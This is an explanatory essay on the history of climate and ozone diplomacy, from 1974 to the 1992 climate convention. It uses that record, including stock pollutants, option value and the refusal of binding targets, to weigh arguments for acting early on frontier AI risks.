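# Climate policy delay as evidence on when to act on AI risks

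## What it means to wait for clearer evidence

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat in the atmosphere, as do methane and several other greenhouse gases. In 1992 governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which aims to stabilise these gases at a level that avoids "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". The treaty did not specify that level or bind any country to a numerical limit. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997 and in force from 2005, set binding limits, but only for industrialised countries and former communist economies. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. The more ambitious of the agreement's two temperature goals was to hold long-term warming to 1.5°C. *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025), an account of that year's UN climate conference by the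 International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), puts the average temperature of 2024 at about 1.55°C above the pre-industrial level.

Governments that resisted binding limits on emissions repeatedly argued that the science should be firmer and that the agreement should include more countries. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since drawn advice from this history. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) counts the fossil-fuel industry among the precedents for using calls for evidence to delay regulation, and a 2026 article in *Resources*, the magazine of a Washington research institute, calls AI "like climate change on steroids".

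### The inference, step by step

Put as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning runs:

1. After 1992 governments put off binding limits on greenhouse gases in order to wait for better science and wider agreement.
2. The delay raised the cost of limiting climate change and weakened the treaties that followed.
3. AI resembles climate change in the respects that made the delay harmful.
4. Governments should therefore act on AI risks early, before the evidence is complete.

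Any of these steps could be wrong even if the others are right. Historians would find it hard to establish whether governments waited for the reasons they gave, since a government with a large coal industry has other motives for emphasizing scientific uncertainty. The claim about the harm done by delay depends on a comparison with a hypothetical binding treaty in the early 1990s, and the answer changes with how strict the treaty is assumed to be and which countries would have complied. The claim also combines two effects, making clean energy more expensive to introduce and damaging diplomacy, and delay might have had only one of them.

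Climate change and AI differ in many ways, but the comparison depends only on whether they share the features that made delay on climate harmful. Even if they do, the case for acting early on AI rests on another assumption that people seldom state, which is that early rules would prevent more harm than they cause, although the people writing them would know less than later legislators.

"Early action" also covers a wide range. In *Uncertainty In Climate Change Policy Analysis*, Jacoby and Prinn (1994) rejected both drastic immediate cuts and doing nothing until firm evidence arrived. They thought advocates of drastic cuts gave too little weight to economic cost and political difficulty, while those who wanted to do nothing forgot that an uncertain estimate can be too low as well as too high, so the harm might turn out much worse than expected.

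### Stocks, options and steps that nobody can undo

Carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant. Its harm depends on the amount that has piled up, and this year's release matters for what it adds to the pile. Credit-card debt works the same way: someone who overspends by £500 a month and cuts that to £250 still owes more every month. Noise is the opposite case, because the nuisance stops when the party does. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, writes the bookkeeping in one line:

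$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \beta E - \delta M$$

Here M is the stock, E the rate of emissions, β the share of emissions that joins the stock, and δ the fraction of the stock that natural processes remove each year. If δ were 1 per cent and all emissions stopped tomorrow, the stock would take about 70 years to fall by half. Carbon dioxide follows no single removal rate, and part of it stays in the air far longer than that. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports a UN Environment Programme estimate that every five years of emissions at the current level adds around 0.1°C to peak warming.

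Warming also lags behind the stock of greenhouse gases in the air, because the ocean has to heat up first. Jacoby and Prinn put the ocean's heat capacity at about a thousand times that of the atmosphere. In their example of a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide, the surface would get 90 per cent of the way to its new temperature in 20 to 30 years if there were no deep ocean. Full adjustment could take several hundred to a thousand years once the deep ocean is included. Someone who waits to see the whole harm will therefore see it long after the gas that causes it has entered the air.

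Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a traveller who may have to cancel can buy a fixed train ticket for £60 or a refundable one for £75. The refundable ticket is cheaper on average if the chance of cancelling is above one in five, and the extra £15 is the price of the option. A government that has not yet spent money on cutting emissions also holds an option, since it can still spend later. But early cuts can preserve an option too, because a smaller stock of greenhouse gases leaves more choices open if climate change turns out worse than expected. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) assigns such a value to early action whenever there is some chance that the irreversibility of climate change will become a real constraint.

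Both the harm and the spending can be irreversible, meaning that they can't be undone or can be undone only at much greater expense. Pindyck gives the example of coal-burning utilities that have to install scrubbers, which clean their exhaust. If the pollution later proves harmless, the utilities can't recover the money, which is a reason to wait. Greenhouse gas concentrations would take many years to decline even under radical emissions cuts, which is a reason to act sooner. A dentist who sees a faint shadow on an X-ray faces both problems, since a cavity could grow if she waits and she could destroy healthy tooth if she drills. Economists in the 1990s built formal models to find out which of the two reasons is stronger.

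Lock-in is slower and harder to see. Suppose a family moves to a house far from any bus stop and buys a second car. The parents then take jobs they can reach only by car, and ten years later giving up the car would mean rearranging everything else. Similarly, a country's existing power stations, pipelines and skills, and the firms that profit from them, commit it to fossil fuels and make switching away from them more expensive.

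In diplomacy, a framework convention is an agreement that sets a goal and creates institutions but leaves specific limits to later agreements. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is one example. IIED's *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* lists its parts, among them a secretariat, a financial mechanism, duties to report, a procedure for adding protocols, and a Conference of the Parties (COP), the regular meeting of the member governments. The treaty lacked what climate negotiators call targets and timetables, which are numerical emission limits with dates by which countries must meet them.

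### What a government may be waiting for

Waiting for clearer evidence usually means waiting to learn how much harm to expect. The preamble to the 1992 climate treaty already stated that rising greenhouse gas concentrations from human activity would on average warm the surface further (United Nations, 1992). The open questions were how much warming would occur, how soon, and with what damage. Jacoby and Prinn argued that waiting is prudent if research will soon reduce the uncertainty and the stock of greenhouse gases will grow only a little in the meantime. If the uncertainty will last, they argued, each decision to wait adds to the risk.

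Judging this kind of waiting requires knowing how fast scientists were learning compared with how fast the stock of greenhouse gases was growing, and whether the answers would have changed anybody's policy. Research may also fail to produce answers. Jacoby and Prinn expected clouds and deep ocean circulation to stay among the main unknowns. They thought parts of the climate might be chaotic, and therefore unpredictable even with a perfect model, and noted that some discoveries increase uncertainty. Pindyck added that a correct temperature forecast would still leave the economic damage unknown, and in 1998 he saw little sign that doubts about that damage would ever be settled for good.

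A government can be sure that climate change is harmful and still wait for cheaper remedies. Whether waiting saves money depends on why prices fall. If laboratory research would make solar panels cheap regardless of how many are sold, a government can save money by waiting. If panels become cheap because factories make more of them, somebody has to buy the expensive ones first, and the price won't fall if everyone waits. The relevant evidence is therefore the cost history of particular technologies and the policies behind them, rather than measurements of the atmosphere.

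Waiting for other countries to join is different from waiting for better climate science. A country that cuts emissions alone bears the whole cost and receives a small part of the benefit, and some of its factories may move to places without limits. Its government may also think it can gain more by offering cuts in a negotiation than by making them unconditionally. Whether waiting helps depends on how other countries respond. They might join because they want the bargain, or only after another country has gone first, and some might stay out whatever happens. Past negotiations offer some evidence about how countries will respond, which even perfect climate science could not provide.

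These reasons for waiting are easy to confuse. Proof that scientists knew enough by 1990 would rule out ignorance as an excuse for delay, but it would not address the worry about countries outside the treaty. The later fall in the price of solar power does not vindicate a government that said it was waiting for better climate models. The same distinctions apply in AI policy, where a government may be waiting for tests that establish how dangerous a model is, for better methods of controlling it, or for rival states to accept the same limits.

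### Frontier AI and the risks in dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering a medical question, whereas a spam filter does only one. A model can stop counting as frontier AI within months, without changing, because more capable models have appeared.

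Some problems with AI are already visible. Data centres need a lot of electricity, and people who live near them often object; the article in Resources cites a report that local opposition has halted or delayed roughly $156 billion of potential investment in the United States. The dispute is mainly about larger future harms. The same article lists massive job losses, the release of powerful biological weapons, widespread disruption of critical infrastructure and, at the extreme, human extinction through a "superintelligence" that could do in hours or days what might otherwise take people years or decades.

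The article's author says "I don't know" how likely these scenarios are, and argues that even a small chance calls for safeguards. Other people dispute the likelihood, the timing or, in the case of extinction, whether the explanation of how it would happen is sound. The evidence is stronger for some scenarios than for others. For disruption of infrastructure, the author cites an existing system, Anthropic's Mythos model, and describes it as potentially able to disrupt power grids and banks. The author treats the extent of job losses as a matter of debate.

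### Dates from 1979 to 2026

IISD and Maizland, in *UN Climate Talks*, both begin the diplomatic story in 1992, but the groundwork is older.

- **1979:** The first World Climate Conference meets in Geneva.
- **1979:** A US National Academy of Sciences panel under Jule Charney estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C.
- **1985:** Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, a framework convention on the ozone layer.
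- **1987:** The Montreal Protocol adds binding limits on chemicals that destroy ozone.
- **1988:** Two UN agencies found the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the science.
- **1990:** The IPCC publishes its first assessment.
- **May 1992:** Governments adopt the UNFCCC in New York, a month before the Rio Earth Summit opens it for signature.
- **March 1994:** The UNFCCC enters into force.
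- **1995:** Governments meeting in Berlin agree to negotiate limits for industrialised countries.
- **July 1997:** The US Senate votes 95 to 0 against joining a treaty that sets new limits for rich countries alone.
- **December 1997:** Governments adopt the Kyoto Protocol.
- **2001:** President George W. Bush rejects the protocol.
- **February 2005:** Kyoto enters into force without the United States.
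- **2008 to 2012:** Kyoto's first round of limits applies.
- **2009:** The Copenhagen conference ends with voluntary pledges.
- **2013 to 2020:** Kyoto's second commitment period runs.
- **December 2015:** Governments adopt the Paris Agreement.
- **November 2016:** The Paris Agreement enters into force.
- **November 2020:** The United States leaves the Paris Agreement for the first time.
- **February 2021:** The United States rejoins.
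- **November 2021:** In Glasgow, COP decisions mention phasing down coal power for the first time.
- **November 2023:** Governments sign a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England.
- **December 2023:** In Dubai, governments call for a transition away from fossil fuels.
- **August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- **January 2025:** President Donald Trump orders a second US exit from the Paris Agreement.
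- **November 2025:** The Belém conference ends without agreement on a fossil-fuel phase-out.
- **8 January 2026:** The UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, responds to the US decision to leave the UNFCCC itself in UNFCCC's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026).
- **27 January 2026:** The second US exit from the Paris Agreement takes effect, with the exit from the UNFCCC due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).
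- **October 2026:** The UN Environment Programme describes a temporary breach of 1.5°C as "inevitable", as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports.
- **November 2026:** The COP31 conference in Antalya closes without its planned pact, which the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

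## The ozone treaty, agreed before the science was settled, 1974 to 1990

People who think governments waited too long on climate often contrast it with the ozone layer, where governments agreed on binding limits while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the damage. Ozone, a form of oxygen, is spread thinly through the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers first used in refrigerators because the alternatives were flammable or poisonous. By the 1970s their main use was to push hairspray and deodorant out of aerosol cans.

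In 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs threatened the ozone layer. The gases survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where strong sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions don't use it up. CFCs last from decades to centuries, which makes them a stock pollutant like carbon dioxide.

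An executive of DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), told a Senate panel that the hypothesis that they damage the ozone layer was "purely speculative", and the industry argued that a year's delay would do no harm. American shoppers still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. As Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Congress in 1977 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and so endanger health, which meant the agency didn't need proof of harm. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs from most aerosols, at little cost. Canada and a few Nordic countries took similar steps.

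The European Community refused to join the bans on CFC aerosols. Britain earned foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. Most European countries settled for voluntary codes, and growth in other uses of CFCs soon offset the reductions from the aerosol bans.

### Forecasts that fell while ozone was disappearing

The US National Academy of Sciences kept revising its estimate of how much ozone would eventually disappear.

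| Year | Who made the forecast | Expected change in ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Rowland and Molina | 7 to 13% loss within 100 years |
| 1976 | National Academy of Sciences | 7.5% loss |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | 16.5% loss, half of it within 30 years |
| 1984 | National Academy of Sciences | possibly a 1% gain |

The first and last rows come from Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), and the middle two from Jacobs's *New assessments of ozone depletion* (1980). Jacobs also mentions doubts in a British government report about whether such estimates meant much. The results depended heavily on the modellers' other assumptions. In the international assessment of 1985, Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues (*Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*) got quite different answers depending on how fast they assumed methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide were rising alongside the CFCs.

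A government that based its policy on these numbers would have reversed it within five years. The academy estimated in 1982 that each 1 per cent loss of ozone would cause 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases of skin cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). If that ratio held for larger losses, the 1979 forecast implied roughly 200,000 to 500,000 extra cases, and the 1984 forecast implied none. A minister reading the later report would reasonably have concluded that new limits were pointless and that the aerosol ban had been a mistake. Members of the US delegation to the international talks had already said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had learned since.

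Ozone over Antarctica was already falling. In October 1982 the Syowa research station there measured unusually low ozone, but according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) timeline, nobody saw the significance until the year after the result was first presented. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone above their own Antarctic base had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. They had at first suspected that their instruments were faulty. No model had predicted anything like this decline, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the extremely cold polar stratosphere.

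Losses elsewhere were smaller. From 1979 onwards ozone fell by about 5 per cent at southern mid-latitudes and by about 5.4 per cent in the northern winter and spring, with no clear trend in the tropics, according to figures compiled by the research centre GDRC. So the 1984 forecast had the wrong sign. These losses don't confirm the 1979 forecast, which assumed continued use of CFCs, because governments ended that use before anyone could test the forecast.

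In *Learning about ozone depletion*, Crutzen and Oppenheimer (2008) use the episode to show how a few observations and a simplified model can mislead policymakers. The episode is an early example of negative learning, in which new research moves expert belief away from what later proves true.

### From Vienna to Montreal

In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to ban CFC aerosols, which would have cost it almost nothing, since it had already banned them. The talks failed to produce a ban. In March 1985 governments agreed instead on the Vienna Convention, a framework convention that obliged members to take "appropriate" action to protect the ozone layer and to cooperate on research, but did not limit anyone's emissions. In an accompanying resolution, introduced by the United States, they told the UN Environment Programme to start negotiating a binding protocol. Hecht and Tirpak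 (1995), in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, treat that resolution as the starting point for what followed, and they record that the United States later wanted a climate treaty on the Vienna model.

The British paper on the ozone hole appeared two months after the Vienna meeting. It transformed the politics, although it didn't establish the hole's cause. In 1986 NASA and the WMO concluded in a detailed review that continued growth in CFC use would cause large ozone losses. That same year DuPont, which had made progress on substitutes, supported an international freeze on emissions.

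In Washington, the question went to the cabinet. Declassified papers collected by Wampler (2015) in *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s* show that in the spring of 1987 the Interior Secretary, the budget office and the trade office tried to reopen the American position. They questioned the science and worried about the effect on industry. The State Department countered with its lawyers' view that an EPA decision to do nothing would not survive in court, given what officials had already said publicly about the risk. So if the talks failed, American firms would probably face limits anyway, while their foreign competitors would not. President Reagan overruled the dissenters.

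The European Community still preferred to "wait and learn" and offered a freeze, while the United States wanted cuts of up to 95 per cent. On 16 September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed on cuts of 50 per cent.

In 1988, after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, the Ozone Trends Panel set up by NASA concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. It also found a significant decline in ozone worldwide. Sunstein lists the panel's findings among those that prepared the way for the treaty, although they came after it. When governments signed, they knew that ozone was collapsing over Antarctica every spring and that models predicted large losses if CFC use kept growing. But scientists had not yet agreed on what caused the hole or established a trend in ozone over the places where most people live.

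### How the treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol required industrialised members to halve their CFCs by 1998 and to freeze halons, a related group of gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Mégie (2006), in *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change*, calculates that the stratosphere could absorb about 200,000 tons of these chemicals a year without chlorine rising above the level at which the ozone hole first appeared. The world was making about a million tons a year, so halving that would have slowed the accumulation of chlorine without stopping it.

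The treaty's review clause rescued it. Article 6, quoted in the preface to WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1998), requires members to reassess the limits regularly based on new scientific, technical and economic information. The first Montreal Protocol Scientific Assessment Panel worked in 1989 and drew on a study of CFC substitutes sponsored by fifteen producing companies. In London in 1990, governments replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. The Europeans now pushed for a clear timetable, and Imperial Chemical Industries had come to see a market in the substitutes. Governments tightened the schedule again in Copenhagen in 1992.

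Two other provisions dealt with countries that might stay out. One required members to restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. DuPont had warned that manufacturers would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. The restrictions made moving much less attractive, because a factory there would lose most of its export market.

Poorer countries got more time and, later, money. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 per cent of its CFCs. The protocol let developing countries increase their use up to a cap for ten years, then gave them ten more years to halve it. A fund, which Sunstein says started with $400 million, helped them pay for the change.

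### The rival explanation: it was cheap

Sunstein thinks the treaty succeeded mainly because it was a very good deal for the United States. He relies on EPA estimates from the time, which the economist Scott Barrett reproduced in *Environment and Statecraft* (2005). The monetary figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only the United States.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
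|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, of which the EPA expected more than five million by 2165 without controls. A 178-year forecast is open to dispute, but the United States would still have gained by acting alone even if the EPA had overstated the benefits sixtyfold. The ratio of benefits to costs looks lower for the world as a whole. Building on a 1997 Canadian study, Sunstein roughly estimates the costs from 1987 to 2060 at $235 billion and the benefits at about $1.1 trillion.

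The lower half of the table shows why the United States wanted a treaty anyway. By 2100, its own cuts would have made almost no difference, because other countries' emissions would have outweighed them. Acting alone would have delayed ozone depletion by several decades, which was a large benefit, but would not have prevented it.

Prominent analyses suggested that Kyoto, unlike the ozone treaty, would be a net loss for the United States. It would spend a lot and gain little by complying alone, and would lose on balance even if every other party complied too. Sunstein does not endorse those figures, but he says officials believed them and acted accordingly. This would explain why the United States led on ozone and resisted on climate, while Britain did the opposite. Barrett's comparison of the two treaties gives more weight to enforcement and to the risk that polluting industries move abroad.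 Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) adds that because CFC substitutes were cheap, rich countries had enough to gain that they could pay poorer ones to join. The likely victims of climate change are relatively poor and can't pay wealthy emitters to stop.

Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, objects that cost-benefit analysis did not decide the matter. In his account, a coalition of scientists and officials overcame long resistance from the White House with help from American manufacturers, who wanted their European rivals to face the same rules. He cites the history by Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator. But Sunstein quotes an insider's account from the same book that describes as "a major break" a study by the President's economic advisers showing that the benefits far outweighed the costs. Magraw (2008), in *The Worst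 of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, doubts that such analysis is reliable and thinks the comparison plays down how different the two problems are.

These accounts conflict less than their authors suggest. A study can win a cabinet argument that began for other reasons, and the State Department's papers show that officials were at least as worried about lawsuits and embarrassment. Grundmann himself agrees that substitutes arrived quickly and that industry had exaggerated the difficulty of the phase-out. Whichever account of the politics is right, the low cost of the phase-out seems to have been necessary for the treaty.

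### How much early action achieved

Early action caused some of the low cost, so the two should not be treated as competing explanations. The aerosol ban gave American companies a reason to look for substitutes and left them with less to lose from a treaty. The 1977 law created the legal threat that the State Department used ten years later. Congress and the EPA took both steps on the basis of a hypothesis, and American negotiators in 1982 thought at least the ban had been a mistake.

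Governments agreed to the treaty before scientists had confirmed what caused the ozone hole, but thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper and only after the shock of the hole's discovery. Before the damage was visible, the theory had led only to aerosol bans in a handful of countries and a convention that set no limits on CFCs.

Ha-Duong, Mégie and Hauglustaine (2003), in *A pro-active stratospheric ozone protection scenario*, estimated what would have happened if the world had started ten years sooner. As Mégie describes the scenario, governments halve production in 1978 and again in the mid-1980s. Chlorine in the stratosphere then levels off in the early 1990s at 1.9 parts per billion, just under the 2 parts at which the ozone hole appeared. In reality it reached 3.8 parts and will not fall below 2 until about 2050. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the faster schedule costs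 about 13 per cent more than the $256 billion they estimate for the actual one. At a rate of 2 per cent, it costs only 3 per cent more.

That is a strong case for early action, but it depends on the second cut. The first cut alone would only have delayed the date when chlorine reached 2 parts per billion from 1980 to about 1988. To avoid the ozone hole, governments would have had to halve production again at almost exactly the time when the official American forecast of ozone loss was close to zero, and before there was a hole to alarm them.

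Mégie assumes that a measured 5 per cent loss of ozone high in the stratosphere would have persuaded them, but their inaction between 1980 and 1984 makes that doubtful.

The later treaty still prevented most of the harm. Mongabay's *In saving the ozone layer we avoided even more intense global warming* (2021) reports that scientists who modelled a world without it found that the ozone layer would have collapsed by 2040 in the worst case. A UN-backed panel now expects full recovery by the 2060s, according to Down To Earth's *The success of the Montreal Protocol can inspire climate action, say scientists* (2023).

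Signing in 1987 instead of waiting for the 1988 panel probably saved about a year. That year was valuable because the world was emitting a million tons of CFCs annually, about five times as much as the stratosphere could clear. The cheap steps taken from 1977 to 1985 probably mattered more. Because of them, when the ozone hole appeared, American companies had begun to adapt, the EPA had a legal duty to act, and governments had agreed to negotiate. None of this would have been enough if CFCs had been as hard to replace in refrigerators and foam as industry once said.

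## The 1992 climate convention and the refusal of binding targets

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded by two UN agencies in 1988, began as a compromise inside the US government. In 1985 scientists meeting at Villach in Austria had urged politicians to explore policies against global warming, and Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, then pressed Washington to act. Most of the federal agencies that discussed a reply opposed a climate treaty, but the EPA and the State Department wanted one. All of them could accept a scientific assessment run by governments.

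Hecht and Tirpak, two EPA officials who took part in those discussions, write that some agencies saw the panel as a way to "buy time" before making serious decisions. Others hoped it would build support for a treaty, as scientific assessments had done for ozone. The panel's first report set off the negotiations that the first group of agencies had hoped to postpone.

In March 1988 the American delegate William Nitze told a UN meeting in Nairobi that the United States would not consider a convention until more was known about climate change and the possible responses, according to the National Security Archive (2026). That summer the Upper Midwest had its worst drought in 50 years, and the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate he was 99 per cent certain that the warmth of the 1980s was not due to chance. A conference in Toronto recommended a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions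 by 2005, which brought targets and timetables into the debate. George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

### Noordwijk, November 1989

Officials in Bush's State Department at first sounded urgent, writing "We simply cannot wait" in a February 1989 briefing paper that Wampler later published. In another paper that month, they said that a major cut in fossil fuels would be costly and that gaps in the science made the cost hard to justify politically. They recommended measures "that we would never regret, whether or not global warming ever occurs", such as using energy more efficiently, planting forests and phasing out CFCs.

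Such measures are called no-regrets policies because they are worth taking even if the feared harm never comes. Insulating a draughty house, for example, pays for itself through lower heating bills. The department could therefore call for immediate action without asking anyone to spend money purely to limit warming. The Secretary of State, James Baker, made the same case in public, then recused himself from the issue because of a potential conflict of interest.

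In November ministers from nearly 70 countries met in Noordwijk in the Netherlands to consider a Dutch draft declaration. William Reilly, who ran the EPA and led the American delegation, had proposed that the United States and other governments discuss a goal of stabilisation by the end of the century. The Los Angeles Times' *Meeting Under a Cloud* reports that Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, and his science adviser, Allan Bromley, opposed the idea. Bromley had just told a Senate committee that he was against programmes designed only to reduce greenhouse gases until there was "a reasonable understanding of the scientific and economic consequences of those programs".

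The text that ministers adopted, reproduced in the United Nations' *Protection of Global Climate for Present and Future Generations of Mankind* (1989), commits industrialised nations to stabilise their emissions "as soon as possible". It presents the year 2000 deadline only as the view of "many industrialized nations". Hecht and Tirpak write that the United States, with support from Japan and the Soviet Union, had blocked specific goals. In a statement kept by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1989), the White House presented the outcome as an agreement that the United States had joined.

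The New York Times' *Losing Earth* (2019) seems too generous in describing the decade that ended in 1989 as "an excellent opportunity to solve the climate crisis", in which the major powers came within several signatures of agreement. The ministers at Noordwijk were drafting a declaration, with the treaty still to come, and arguing about holding emissions steady. The declaration cites estimates that stabilising atmospheric concentrations could require cutting global emissions by more than half. If the United States had agreed to the year 2000 as a target date, it would have found that date more awkward to refuse in 1992, but the declaration would not have obliged anyone to burn less coal.

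### What the IPCC was sure of in 1990

In the IPCC's *Policymakers Summary*, which came out in 1990, scientists sorted their findings by how confident they were.

| Confidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Certain | Human emissions are substantially raising greenhouse gas concentrations, and this will warm the surface further |
| Calculated with confidence | Holding carbon dioxide and other long-lived gases at their current concentrations would take immediate emission cuts of more than 60% |
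| Predicted from models | With few or no controls, the planet will warm by about 0.3°C per decade (range 0.2 to 0.5°C) |
| Uncertain | The timing, size and regional pattern of the warming, because of clouds, oceans, ice sheets and the sources and sinks of the gases |
| Judgement | The planet has warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century, which could be largely natural variation |

The scientists thought it unlikely that anyone would detect the human effect unequivocally for a decade or more. A government that insisted on seeing this effect in the temperature record before acting was therefore choosing to wait until about 2000 at the earliest. The scientists also said that the longer emissions kept rising, the deeper the cuts would have to be to stabilise concentrations at a given level. They estimated that if people had stopped emitting carbon dioxide altogether in 1990, about half of the increase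 they had caused would still be in the air in 2100.

American officials had few complaints about the underlying science. In the Department of Energy's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) Working Group 1 Report* (1990), an internal memo to the Energy Secretary, they called the IPCC's full report of about 200 pages "a fair assessment". But they thought the two short summaries made too strong a case for global warming. The scientists had written that rising concentrations "will" enhance the greenhouse effect, and the officials wanted to change this to "may". They also thought the finding about cuts of 60 per cent did not belong in a scientific assessment. They advised the department to promote the full report and play down the summaries.

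The second objection has some merit, since a reader could easily mistake a calculation of what stabilisation requires for a recommendation to stabilise. Accepting the first would have weakened one of the few statements that the scientists called certain, and ministers who receive a 200-page report and a three-page summary usually read the summary.

Bush's speeches combined scientific and economic caution. In early 1990 he said that his goal was "matching policy commitments to emerging scientific knowledge" while protecting the benefits of economic growth (quoted in Washington Monthly, *Beating Around the Bush, Part II*, 2015). According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), officials had argued over the text for days and Sununu wanted more about the uncertainties, although the White House denied that he had ordered anyone to tone it down. At another conference that year, Bush described a television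 debate between a scientist who thought the Earth could be nine degrees Fahrenheit warmer by the end of the next century and one who saw no evidence of rapid change. "Now, where does that leave us?" he asked. About 300 scientists had helped write and review the IPCC's report, but a talk show with two guests makes opinion look evenly divided however many scientists are on each side.

Ministers met again in Geneva in November 1990 for the Second World Climate Conference and set neither targets nor a date. The Christian Science Monitor's *Global-Warming Conference Sets No Goals on Gases* reports that the United States and the Soviet Union held back and Saudi Arabia opposed limits on carbon dioxide. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said that it would be folly to wait for absolute proof, and some 30 small island nations formed a coalition to demand immediate action. According to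 a newsletter quoted in Grist's *Everything Old Is New Again*, Western Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand said they could cut emissions through energy efficiency at no net cost. If they were right, a modest target was a no-regrets policy, and the American objection to it had to rest on something other than cost.

### The bargaining of 1991 and 1992

Developing countries thought the IPCC had neglected their concerns, and they refused to negotiate under the two agencies that ran it. In December 1990 the UN General Assembly therefore set up its own negotiating committee, as the United Nations legal history recounts. The committee first met in Chantilly, Virginia, in February 1991, at the invitation of the United States.

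The United States wanted governments to adopt no-regrets measures, count all greenhouse gases together, and set voluntary aims. It called counting the gases together the "comprehensive approach". The economic argument for this was sound, because a country could start with whichever gas was cheapest to cut and could also take credit for planting forests. But the approach also gave credit for phasing out CFCs, which governments had already agreed to do to protect the ozone layer. The White House put CFCs at about a quarter of US greenhouse emissions, so eliminating them would have let emissions of the other gases grow by a third without raising the total. The Europeans objected, and the United States eventually left CFCs out.

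European governments wanted targets and timetables in the treaty. Germany promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25 to 30 per cent by 2005, and Britain to return to 1990 levels by the same year. Some of these cuts would cost them little. In an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, Robert Reinstein, the chief American negotiator, recalls that Germany got a 20 per cent reduction from taking over East Germany and closing its dirtiest plants. Britain was already switching from coal to North Sea gas.

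Reinstein also believes that the Europeans envied American energy resources and wanted to "shackle us", but he offers little evidence beyond his experience as a trade negotiator. Hecht and Tirpak think that many European governments used targets to show leadership by challenging the United States. All of these witnesses worked for the American side, but later events give their claims some support. By 1994 the European Community had still not agreed on the carbon tax at the centre of its plans. The Clinton State Department's *Climate Change Policy Decision Paper* noted that most of the countries with firm targets had made little progress in choosing measures to meet them.

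Developing countries argued that industrialised nations had caused the problem and should pay for the remedy. Some wanted no obligations at all. India proposed that poorer countries' commitments should depend on the money they received, and governments wrote that principle into the treaty. The developing countries had little else in common, since they included both oil exporters afraid of losing revenue and islands threatened by rising seas. Stephanie Kinney, who worked with Reinstein, says that the group's role was "to deny a global solution unless the West paid them to behave better". India saw the money as fair compensation for limiting growth that richer countries had enjoyed without limits. In February 1992 the United States made a partial concession, offering $75 million, partly for the treaty's main fund and partly for studies in developing countries.

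The United States would not compromise on targets. In mid-1991 Britain suggested that Europe would accept the comprehensive approach, excluding CFCs, if the Americans accepted gradually phased-in targets, but they refused. Japan proposed that each country state what it would do and let others review its pledge. Environmental groups called this "Hedge and Retreat", and the developing countries declared it dead. Governments adopted much the same idea in Paris in 2015.

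Bush would not promise to attend the Rio summit until he had a treaty he could accept, and other leaders did not want a summit or a treaty without him. In the spring of 1992, British officials drafted a non-binding paragraph on emissions at the State Department. Bush approved it and telephoned other heads of state for their support. Many European governments accepted it reluctantly, and the negotiators adopted the convention on 9 May.

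### What the treaty says

Article 2 of the convention sets the objective of avoiding dangerous interference with the climate. This objective concerns the total amount of greenhouse gases in the air, but it doesn't include a number. Sue Biniaz, for decades the State Department's lead climate lawyer, explains in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026) that scientists at the time could not quantify what was dangerous.

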